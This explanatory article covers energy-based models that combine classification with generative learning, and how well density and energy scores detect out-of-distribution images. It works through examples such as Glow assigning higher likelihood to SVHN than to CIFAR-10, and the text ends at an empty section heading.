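# Energy-based models that combine discriminative and generative learning, and how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs

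## What energy-based models are and why researchers combine the two kinds of learning

An energy-based model assigns every possible input a single number, called its energy. Training lowers the energy of inputs that resemble the training data and raises it for others, so a low energy indicates that an input is typical. Around 2019, several groups began training neural networks to do this and classify inputs at the same time. Much of the interest comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than the training data. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number "ship" or "frog", sometimes with high confidence, because it can only choose among the classes it was trained on.

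### Two kinds of learning

Discriminative learning fits p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. Generative learning fits p(x), the probability of the input, or p(x, y), the probability of input and label together.

Suppose a crate holds 50 red apples, 10 yellow apples and 40 yellow lemons. To guess a yellow fruit's type from its colour, a discriminative model only needs to learn p(lemon | yellow) = 40/50 = 0.8. A generative model must also learn how common yellow fruit is, p(yellow) = 0.5, and multiplying the two gives the joint probability of a yellow lemon, 0.4. Adding another 20 yellow apples and 80 yellow lemons leaves p(lemon | yellow) at 0.8 but raises p(yellow) to 0.75. The generative model gives a blue fruit zero probability, while a neural classifier whose outputs must add up to one still divides that total between apple and lemon.

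### Energies and the partition function

An energy-based model (EBM) is a way of writing down a generative model. The definition, which Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use as a common frame for most of the field, is short:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

E is the energy, usually the output of a neural network. Z, the partition function, is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose only three inputs are possible, with energies 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials of the negative energies are 1, 0.368 and 0.050. Z is their sum, 1.418, and dividing each by Z gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Adding 5 to all three energies would not change the probabilities, because it multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

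Z is easy to compute when there are only three possible inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits, and nobody can compute the sum over all of them. Ranking inputs under one model does not require Z, because Z is the same for every x and the difference between two log-probabilities is the difference between two energies. Being unable to compute Z is a problem for training and for comparing likelihoods between two models.

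In return, researchers have more freedom in choosing the network. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, point out that models with a computable likelihood have to take particular forms, such as a sequence of predictions, one variable at a time, or an invertible network. In an energy-based model, almost any network that outputs a number can serve as the energy, including architectures refined for classification, provided the integral is finite.

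### Training by contrast

The usual way to fit a generative model is to adjust the weights so that the training data become as probable as possible. For an EBM the log-probability of one training example is

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

and training needs its gradient with respect to the weights. The first term is easy, since ordinary backpropagation delivers the gradient of E(x). The second looks hopeless, because Z depends on the weights too. But differentiating it gives

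∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(−E(x′)) (−∇E(x′)) dx′ = −∫ p(x′) ∇E(x′) dx′

The fraction exp(−E(x′))/Z is the model's own density, so the intractable integral turns into an average over samples from the model. Putting the pieces together:

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) + average of ∇E(x′) over samples x′ from the model

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of whatever the model currently generates. In the three-input example, suppose each energy is a free parameter, and half the training data are copies of the first input and half are copies of the third. The gradient for each energy is the model's probability minus the input's share of the data, which gives +0.205, +0.260 and −0.465. A training step therefore raises the first energy even though that input occurs in the data, because its probability under the model is 0.705 and its share of the data is only 0.5. The step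 lowers only the third energy, which also changes the most. When the model's probabilities match the data, the two terms cancel and learning stops.

The samples on the right-hand side are called negative samples. Dai and Du show that most EBM training methods use this contrast and differ mainly in where the negatives come from. Noise contrastive estimation, for instance, draws them from a fixed noise distribution and trains the model to distinguish data from noise. This avoids sampling from the model, but the model learns little if the noise is easy to distinguish from the data.

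### Drawing samples from the model

For images, most of the work on hybrid models draws its negatives by Langevin sampling, also known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The procedure starts from some image, often random noise. It computes how the energy would change if each pixel changed, holding the weights fixed, moves the image a small step downhill, and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel. Then it repeats:

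x_new = x − (α/2) ∇E(x) + noise of variance α

Here the gradient is with respect to the input x, and Z does not affect it because Z does not depend on x. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the process as noisy descent on the energy.

A one-dimensional example shows why the noise is needed. Let E(x) = x²/2, whose exact density is the standard bell curve, with variance 1. With α = 0.1 and a start at x = 3, the downhill step moves the point to 2.85, and the noise then shifts it by about 0.3 in either direction. The point would settle at zero if there were no noise. Instead, its positions over a long run form a bell curve with variance 1.03. The extra 0.03 comes from taking steps of finite size. An accept-or-reject test after each step would remove this error, but most people who train EBMs omit the test.

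Researchers also depart from the sampling formula in larger ways. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used a step size of α = 2 on images with pixel values between −1 and 1. At that step size, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, which would overwhelm the image, but they used 0.01, about 140 times less. The result is closer to plain gradient descent with a little noise. They acknowledge that it is no longer strictly a valid sampler, but defend it because it works.

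The other way to reduce computation is to run fewer sampling steps. A run of steps is called a chain, and it is guaranteed to produce samples from the model only if it is infinitely long and its step size shrinks to zero. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each chain at a training example and stops after a few steps. Persistent contrastive divergence continues the chains from the previous training step, so they become long over the course of training even though each update adds only a few steps. A common variant stores many past samples in a replay buffer and restarts some of them from noise. Grathwohl and colleagues kept 10,000 images in their buffer, restarted chains 5% of the time and ran 20 steps per update. Chains that started from noise at every update needed at least 80 steps.

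### What short chains leave wrong

A short chain ends near where it began. Dai and Du note that if the energy is low in some region far from the data, chains that start at the data rarely visit that region, so training rarely corrects it. An OOD input in such a region would pass as typical.

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. They trained convolutional networks as energy functions on several image sets, using chains of 100 steps from random noise, and got realistic flowers and faces. When they ran the chains for longer, the images became garish and oversaturated, and their energy fell far below that of real photographs. The earlier models they examined had the same problem. An EBM assigns higher probability to lower energy, so these models treat the garish images as much more probable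 than the training data. The researchers therefore conclude that the energy does not approximate a density, however realistic the short-run images look.

For a fixed energy, the gap between the chain's distribution and the model's shrinks steadily to zero as the chain lengthens, according to a proof cited in *Learning Latent Space Energy-Based Prior Model* (2020). During training, however, the energy changes too, so adding steps alone may not help. Nijkamp and colleagues found that when the noise is too weak, the network scales its gradients so that a chain covers just the distance from noise to data in the steps available, and doubling the number of steps halves the size of each one. They fixed this by matching the noise to the spread of the data and running the chains long enough to settle, which took about 20,000 steps per update from noise, or 500 with persistent chains. The same group's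 companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), instead treats the short-run sampler as the trained model and doesn't claim to have learned a density.

That trade-off is reasonable for generating images, but more concerning for detection, which uses the energy itself. Still, a detector only needs to rank the inputs it actually receives in the right order, so a false energy minimum among oversaturated images does no harm if nobody submits one. Only experiments can show whether a badly normalized energy ranks real datasets correctly.

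### Discriminative learning without labels

A discriminative objective can also be built without labels. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) defines self-supervised learning as inventing a target for each unlabelled image and then using ordinary supervised learning to predict it. Often the network is trained to give similar outputs, or representations, for two altered copies ("views") of one image, such as a crop and a recoloured version. It could do this by giving the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse, and the main families of methods differ in how they prevent it. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also push apart the outputs for different images, called negatives. *Learning by Sorting* (2023) notes that these methods need large batches or a memory bank to supply enough strong negatives. Negative-free methods use only matching views. One of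 them, Barlow Twins, prevents collapse by pushing the correlation matrix between the outputs for the two views towards the identity, so that different output features do not duplicate each other, according to *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (2022). Cluster-based methods such as DeepCluster group the representations and use the groups as if they were class labels. *Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022) notes that some authors call all of these methods contrastive.

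The contrastive family has the closest link to energies. Its standard loss, InfoNCE, trains the network to pick out an image's partner from a batch of candidates, and Dai and Du show that this is a form of noise contrastive estimation for an energy defined on pairs. The loss compares candidates for a given image and, like a classifier's loss, does not measure how common that image is.

### The case for one network, and the worries

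The main argument for hybrid training is that a classifier does not learn how probable its inputs are. A classifier can be written as an energy E(x, y) over inputs and labels. Dividing exp(−E(x, y)) by its sum over the labels, for one fixed input, gives p(y|x). Dividing by the total over all inputs and labels gives p(x, y). If the energies of all labels for some input rise by the same amount, p(y|x) does not change, but p(x) falls. Classification training therefore leaves undetermined one number per input, which a density model needs. Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom to build their joint energy-based model, treating a classifier's outputs as energies.

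A density model has the opposite gap. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed, while its class label carries at most 3.3 bits. A model can therefore get very close to the best achievable likelihood while representing almost nothing that separates a cat from a truck. This may be part of why density models have sometimes assigned higher likelihood to a different dataset than to their own training data. Researchers hope that a network shared between the two kinds of learning would reduce both gaps, with the labels steering its features towards objects and the generative term setting the overall level of the energy. The generative term can also use unlabelled images.

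Energy-based models are a practical choice for combining discriminative and generative learning because they can start from a classifier. Earlier hybrids started from generative architectures and were less accurate. In the comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues, two models built on invertible networks classified 70.3% and 67.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard classifier.

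The opposing concern is that the two objectives compete. A network has a limited number of weights, and those that model backgrounds and lighting are not available for telling dog breeds apart. Results from the same paper suggest that the loss in accuracy is modest. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, one architecture reached 74.2% accuracy as a plain classifier and 72.2% with the generative term. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell further, from 95.8% to 92.9%, but the hybrid also omitted batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations. Removing that layer alone raised the error rate from 4.2% to 6.4%, which leaves only about 0.7 points of the drop for the generative term. Neither comparison separates the effect of competition for capacity from that of noisy gradients.

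Unstable training was the bigger problem. Grathwohl and colleagues' models regularly diverged, and they restarted training with lower learning rates or more sampling steps. They traced some failures to single samples from the replay buffer whose energy was higher than that of random noise. One such sample produced gradients orders of magnitude larger than the rest of the batch, and they could not solve the problem by clipping the gradients without hurting performance. Sampling is also slow, because each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one update of an ordinary classifier. With 20 steps per update, training takes roughly 20 times as much computation. Much of the later research on these hybrids aims to keep the generative term but remove the sampler.

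### How to measure detection

An OOD detector gives each input a score and compares it to a threshold. When the score is energy, the detector accepts inputs below the threshold and rejects the rest. Many papers flip the sign, so that a higher score means a more typical input. Whoever deploys the detector has to set the threshold from in-distribution data, because nobody has collected the out-of-distribution inputs in advance.

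Here are ten inputs in order of energy, five from the training distribution ("in") and five from elsewhere ("out"):

| Energy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | in | in | in | in | out | out | in | out | out | out |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random "in" input has lower energy than a random "out" input. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The "in" inputs with energies 1, 2, 3 and 4 have lower energy than all five "out" inputs, which makes 20 correct pairs. The one with energy 7 has lower energy than three of them, so the AUROC is 23/25 = 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the inputs in the wrong order, and reversing the sign of the energy here would give 0.08.

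FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, the threshold must accept all of them, so it has to be just above 7. The OOD inputs at 5 and 6 are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. The same ranking therefore scores well on AUROC but poorly on FPR95, because of the single in-distribution input at 7. If that input were at 4.5, the AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be zero. On real test sets with thousands of images, no single input affects the result this much, but FPR95 still depends on the most unusual few per cent of the in-distribution data, which affect the AUROC much less.

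Both figures belong to a pair of datasets, one for training and one to play the outsider. Researchers speak of near OOD when the two resemble each other in content and of far OOD when they plainly differ. A handful of image collections recur in almost every paper, and the larger pictures usually have to shrink to match the training images:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and is the most common training set.
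- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 other classes, which makes it the standard near-OOD test for CIFAR-10.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from street photographs, also at 32 by 32 pixels, and is a far-OOD test for either CIFAR set.
- CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces.
- Textures, or the Describable Textures Dataset, has 5,640 close-ups of surfaces and patterns in 47 categories, most of them without any central object.
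- ImageNet, in its usual version, offers about 1.28 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes, and serves both as an outsider for CIFAR models and as a much harder training set.

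## Image density models that rate the wrong dataset as more likely

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to fit a density model to the training data and reject anything it rates as improbable. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. By 2018, neural networks could compute likelihoods for small photographs, and *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested Bishop's proposal with such models. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 itself.

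### The experiment

They trained three kinds of model, none of which needs Langevin sampling. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel value at a time and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a code, reconstructs it and yields an approximate likelihood. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z with a simple density, usually a standard Gaussian. Its likelihood is exact:

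log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. If we treat −log p(x) as an energy, its partition function is exactly one.

The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per dimension. Besides the colour photographs, the researchers used MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing).

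| Glow trained on | Evaluated on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The gap of 1.075 bits per pixel value between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 values, so on average the model gives a house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. The histograms of log-likelihood show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher values than CIFAR-10, so a few odd images cannot account for the gap. PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same pattern. Glow trained on CelebA also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. Glow trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet,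 and slightly higher likelihood to the two CIFAR sets. Averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout.

The failure does not occur when the training and test datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN correctly assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST correctly assigns lower likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. Success with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data therefore does not show that a detector has solved the problem, because plain likelihood already works in that case.

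One cause may be that house numbers take few bits to encode whichever of the two datasets the model was trained on. In the table, they take 2.389 bits under the model trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.057 under the model trained on house numbers, a difference of only 0.33.

### How far below chance

Nalisnick and colleagues did not report an AUROC. Later values come from Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*; the JEM paper by Grathwohl and colleagues; and Du, Li and colleagues (2021), *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*. All three papers train models on CIFAR-10 and rank images by likelihood. PixelCNN++ is a refined version of PixelCNN.

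| Source | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues | Glow | 0.083 | 0.582 | 0.621 |
| Serrà and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.083 | 0.526 | 0.624 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Du and colleagues | Glow | 0.24 | 0.55 | – |
| Du and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.32 | 0.63 | – |

One paper reports a figure of 0.05 for Glow on SVHN and another reports 0.24, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The two papers report the same figures to two decimals for CIFAR-100 and for a set of blended CIFAR-10 images (0.51), so it seems unlikely that they used completely different Glow models. Every value for SVHN is far below 0.5, but how much a new method improves on Glow depends on which baseline its paper quotes.

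Reversing the score would turn 0.05 into 0.95, but it would also lower CelebA from 0.57 to 0.43 and make random noise, which likelihood detects perfectly, look like the most typical input.

### Variance and complexity

The first suspected cause was Glow's volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues split the likelihood into p_z and the volume term, and found that p_z was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. They then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. It still gave SVHN a higher likelihood, so the volume term cannot be the whole cause.

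The constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse, and a one-dimensional example gives the idea. A Gaussian fitted to data with mean 0 and variance 4 has log p(x) = −x²/8 plus a constant. The first term averages −4/8 = −0.5 over the training data but −1/8 = −0.125 over other data with mean 0 and variance 1, so the other data are more likely under the model. If the Gaussian is fitted to the narrow data instead, the term becomes −x²/2. It then averages −0.5 over the narrow data and −2 over the wide data, which reproduces the asymmetry because the training data are now correctly rated as more likely.

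SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the variances of its three colour channels, summed over pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Given these statistics, a second-order approximation predicts that constant-volume Glow will assign SVHN a higher likelihood whatever the network's weights, which would explain why averaging five models did not help. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood for both datasets, as this account predicts. The derivation does not cover ordinary Glow, because its volume term varies with the image.

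Serrà and colleagues proposed a broader explanation, that likelihood depends mostly on an image's complexity. They ran Glow and PixelCNN++ on twelve image sets. Under the models trained on CIFAR-10, single-colour images had the highest likelihood, followed by greyscale sets with mostly black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. To vary only complexity, they averaged noise images over increasingly large blocks of pixels and enlarged the results to the original size, and found that likelihood rose with block size.

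Next they measured an image's complexity as its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. File size alone, with smaller files counted as more typical, gives an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as Glow's 0.083, even though the compressor was not trained on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, file size gives 0.414 and Glow 0.621, so the trained model does add some information.

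If complexity is the problem, subtracting it should help. With L(x) for the compressed size in bits per dimension, their corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where −log₂ p(x) is also per dimension and a high S marks an outsider. Suppose a model needs 2.4 bits for a house number and 3.5 for a photograph of a dog, while the compressor needs 2.2 and 4.5. Likelihood ranks the house number as more typical. S is 0.2 for the house number and −1.0 for the dog, so the order is now correct.

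On SVHN, the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.736 with Glow and only 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Even 0.736 overstates how well the method detects CIFAR-100 images, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the in-distribution set, and unseen CIFAR-10 test images already score 0.618 against those. Results also depend on the compressor, with Glow's AUROC on SVHN ranging from 0.787 with PNG to 0.974 with JPEG2000.

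### Backgrounds and likelihood ratios

Subtracting two code lengths amounts to taking a likelihood ratio, since a compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L). Ren and colleagues had proposed such a ratio earlier in 2019 for a different reason. According to Serrà and colleagues, Ren's group blamed "background statistics", such as the number of black pixels around an MNIST digit. Their remedy is to train a second model on randomly corrupted copies of the training images. The corruption is meant to destroy the object while keeping the background statistics, so dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's should cancel the effect of the background.

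Suppose a model trained on clothing images gives a picture of a shoe a negative log-likelihood of 800, with 300 from the background and 500 from the shoe. A picture of a digit, which has more black around it, gets 700, with 100 from the background and 600 from the digit. The digit's lower total makes it look more typical of the clothing dataset. Suppose a second model, of backgrounds, gives the same values for the two backgrounds but 650 for the shoe and 600 for the digit, for totals of 950 and 700. Subtracting these from the first model's totals leaves −150 for the shoe and 0 for the digit, which correctly ranks the shoe as more typical.

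Ren and colleagues' ratio reached 0.912 on SVHN for models trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.997 on MNIST for models trained on FashionMNIST. These scores are only limited evidence for their explanation, because the compressor-based ratio does at least as well (0.950 and 0.998) without separating background from object. Their method also has two settings to tune and needs both models to capture the background equally well.

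### Local pixel patterns

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines what the network learns rather than properties of the images such as complexity and background. A flow such as Glow consists of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves one unchanged, and uses it to decide how to scale and shift the other. To raise the likelihood, the layer has to predict the second part well from the first, and in a photograph neighbouring pixels are usually the best guide. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows learn these local correlations, along with general transformations that are not specific to the training set. The rule that a pixel probably matches its neighbour holds for images of dogs and works even better on the smooth surfaces in images of house numbers.

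Kirichenko and colleagues changed the coupling layers to make the flow focus more on the content of the images, and this improved out-of-distribution detection. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) gives more detail. It describes a bottleneck inside the coupling networks, which forces them to summarize the image before predicting anything, and the use of features from another network in place of raw pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also say that the properties that let flows generate sharp images can harm detection.

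This is the best-supported of the accounts, because changing the supposed cause changed the result. It also fits Grathwohl and colleagues' finding that giving Glow class labels during training raised its AUROC on SVHN only from 0.05 to 0.07, so the labels did not make the flow model the classes in a useful way. Bottlenecks and labels may work differently in energy-based models.

The pattern may also be particular to images. The 2026 paper *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* sets out to explain why it seldom appears in tabular data, which has no neighbouring pixels.

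### Typical sets

In many dimensions, samples from a distribution can almost never fall near its point of highest density. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1 each, so a typical sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density at that distance is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^1536, or roughly 10⁶⁶⁷. Nearly all samples still fall in a thin shell around that distance, because the shell has so much more volume than the region near the centre.

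The typical set is the region that contains nearly all the samples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that SVHN lies outside the typical set, in a region of high density like the centre of the Gaussian. Their test rejects inputs whose log-likelihood is too far above or below the training average, and they report success on several of the hard dataset pairs.

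A two-sided test can only work if out-of-distribution images have different likelihoods from the training data. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version on single images with Glow. It scored 0.845 on SVHN, but only 0.576 on CIFAR-100 and 0.458 on CelebA, whose likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10. They also list 0.420 on SVHN for the original test, but that figure comes from a different model and set-up, with images judged in pairs. Grathwohl and colleagues instead scored images by the size of the gradient of log p(x), reasoning that density should change quickly around a likely but atypical point. With Glow, this gave 0.95 on SVHN and 0.29 on CelebA, so the failure moved from SVHN to CelebA.

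Typicality also does not explain why SVHN would lie near the peak. *Machine Learning* (2025) points to directions in which the training data vary very little, which can dominate the likelihood. Suppose a Gaussian model has one wide direction for an image's content and ten narrow ones for fine texture. Each direction adds half the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, to −log p(x). A training image one standard deviation from the mean in all eleven directions has a total of 5.5. A smooth image three standard deviations out in content, but at the mean in every texture direction, has a total of only 4.5, so it is more likely even though its content is unusual. On this view, typicality and the local-pixel account describe the same failure.

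### Why a perfect density might still fail

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density offers no guarantee, whereas the previous explanations leave open the possibility that a better model would solve the problem. Their argument is that density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

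One dimension is enough to see this. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The point x = 0.9 has density 1.8 and x = 0.2 has density 0.4, so 0.2 looks more anomalous. Now record z = x⁴ instead. No information is lost, since the fourth root recovers x. The density of z is the old density divided by the slope of the map:

p(z) = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²)

The first point now has density 0.62 and the second 12.5, so their ranking has reversed. The probability of drawing an x below 0.2 is still 0.04, but those values now lie between 0 and 0.0016 in the new coordinate. If we had recorded z = x² instead, the density would have been 1 everywhere, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test could have rejected anything.

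Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density follow that ranking, and changing a single coordinate is enough. In two or more dimensions, such a change can also swap the densities of any chosen inlier and outlier without altering the overall distribution. Knowing that the data follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to determine which points are anomalous. They argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer in any invertible representation, as an ideal classifier would, but the answers of density-based detectors can change with the representation.

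The proof shows that some representations fail, but it does not establish how well pixels work. One objection is that nobody represents photographs in coordinates chosen to make detection fail. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely tamper with inputs to defeat a detector, but they point out that pixel values result from camera settings, processing and resizing that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind.

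Another objection to Le Lan and Dinh's argument comes from a concurrent paper they discuss, which assumes that the training distribution and the outliers never overlap. The true density of a house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution is then zero in any coordinates, so the failure must come from the trained model. Le Lan and Dinh reply, correctly, that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the distributions overlap everywhere. But the overlap could be so small that the true density of a house number in pixel space is still extremely low. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that density will identify outliers, and doesn't establish what caused the experimental failure.

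The argument about changes of coordinates is also harder to apply to digital images, because their pixel values are whole numbers. A model such as PixelCNN can give each possible image an actual probability, and relabelling the images does not change it. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly, though how finely to divide the pixel values remains an arbitrary choice. PixelCNN still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, so changes of coordinates cannot be the only explanation.

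A ratio of two densities does not change under a change of variable. In the example, dividing 2x by a uniform background density of 1 gives 2x. Changing to z divides both densities by 4x³, so the ratio is still 2x. This is a reason to favour the ratios of Ren and Serrà over raw likelihood, but choosing the background distribution amounts to guessing what the outliers will look like.

### Newer models and diffusion

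The problem persists in better generative models. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) again shows that Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, assigns higher likelihood to SVHN than to the dataset it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares flows of different sizes trained on CelebA and finds little connection between how well they model faces and how well they detect CIFAR-10 images. In a Gaussian example from the same paper, detection steadily improves as the model gets worse.

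Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in many small steps, show the same weakness. According to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023), image complexity strongly affects the likelihood they assign through the low-noise steps, where only fine detail is left to restore. The paper corrects for complexity with a ratio and reports results comparable to those of the best generative detectors. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies a typicality test to single images and reports large gains, but its out-of-distribution test sets are SVHN and artificial images, none of which are near-OOD.

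Kim (2026) proposes a fix in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that perturbs the input images without changing the trained flow. The less an image resembles a stored set of in-distribution examples, the more strongly the method perturbs it, which makes the image more complex and lowers its likelihood. Kim reports that the method still ranks in-distribution inputs as more likely even when the flow receives only noise in place of each image. If so, detection probably depends mostly on the comparison with the stored examples and little on what the flow has learned about images.

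The strongest evidence that likelihood can detect out-of-distribution inputs comes from modeling image representations instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) computed diffusion-model likelihoods on the outputs of pre-trained image encoders and found that they performed on par with state-of-the-art detectors. They attribute likelihood's failures to properties of pixel space rather than an inherent flaw in likelihood. Le Lan and Dinh's argument still rules out a guarantee, because a change of coordinates can also alter densities in feature space. In practice, the encoder's training determines which differences between images are large in that space.

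## Energy models trained without labels

Unlike Glow and PixelCNN, an energy-based model needs no special architecture, and its training explicitly raises the energy of images to which it wrongly assigns low energy. *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) tested whether such a model detects out-of-distribution inputs better. Its model, usually called IGEBM, was trained on CIFAR-10 without labels and reached an AUROC of 0.63 on SVHN. In the same comparison, Glow scored 0.24 and PixelCNN++ 0.32.

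### A plain energy model

IGEBM's energy is the output of a residual network, a common design for image classifiers. Langevin chains supply the negative samples, starting from a replay buffer 95% of the time and from random noise otherwise. To keep training stable, Du and Mordatch also needed spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the energy can change between nearby images, and a small penalty on the squared energies. The penalty stops the energies from drifting, which the main objective allows because it depends only on the difference in energy between real and generated images.

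IGEBM did better than chance on SVHN but scored only 0.48 on Textures and 0.30 on single-colour images, so it still usually rated single-colour images as more typical than photographs. It scored 0.70 on blends of two CIFAR-10 images and 1.0 on random noise. Du and Mordatch emphasize the average of 0.62 over these five sets. Excluding random noise, which Glow and PixelCNN++ also detect perfectly, IGEBM's average is 0.53. Later papers list scores for IGEBM of 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on CelebA.

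Even the improvement on SVHN may not be robust. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) reports 0.371 for IGEBM on SVHN and 0.477 on CelebA. It is unclear why these figures are so much lower. If they are correct, IGEBM fails in the same way as the density models, though less severely. Replacing a normalized density with an energy is therefore not enough for reliable out-of-distribution detection.

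### Regions that short chains never reach

Du and Mordatch say their negative samples help remove spurious minima, which are regions of low energy far from the data that chains starting at the data rarely reach. Suppose the data lie near x = 2 on a line, and the network also assigns low energy to points near x = 8. With a Langevin step size of 0.1, the noise moves a point by about 0.32 per step, so over 20 steps where the energy is flat, a chain typically moves about 1.4 from its starting point. Almost no chain that starts at the data reaches 8, so training with these chains leaves the spurious minimum in place.

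Yoon and colleagues show this with two-dimensional data in eight clusters. When chains started at the data, the model kept a false region of high density in the middle, where no negative samples landed. Persistent chains without restarts bunched together and covered only some of the clusters, so the estimated density kept oscillating. Restarting 5% of the chains from noise gave good samples but a poor density estimate. The researchers attribute the poor estimate to the problem that Nijkamp and colleagues described with short chains started from noise.

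### Repairing contrastive divergence

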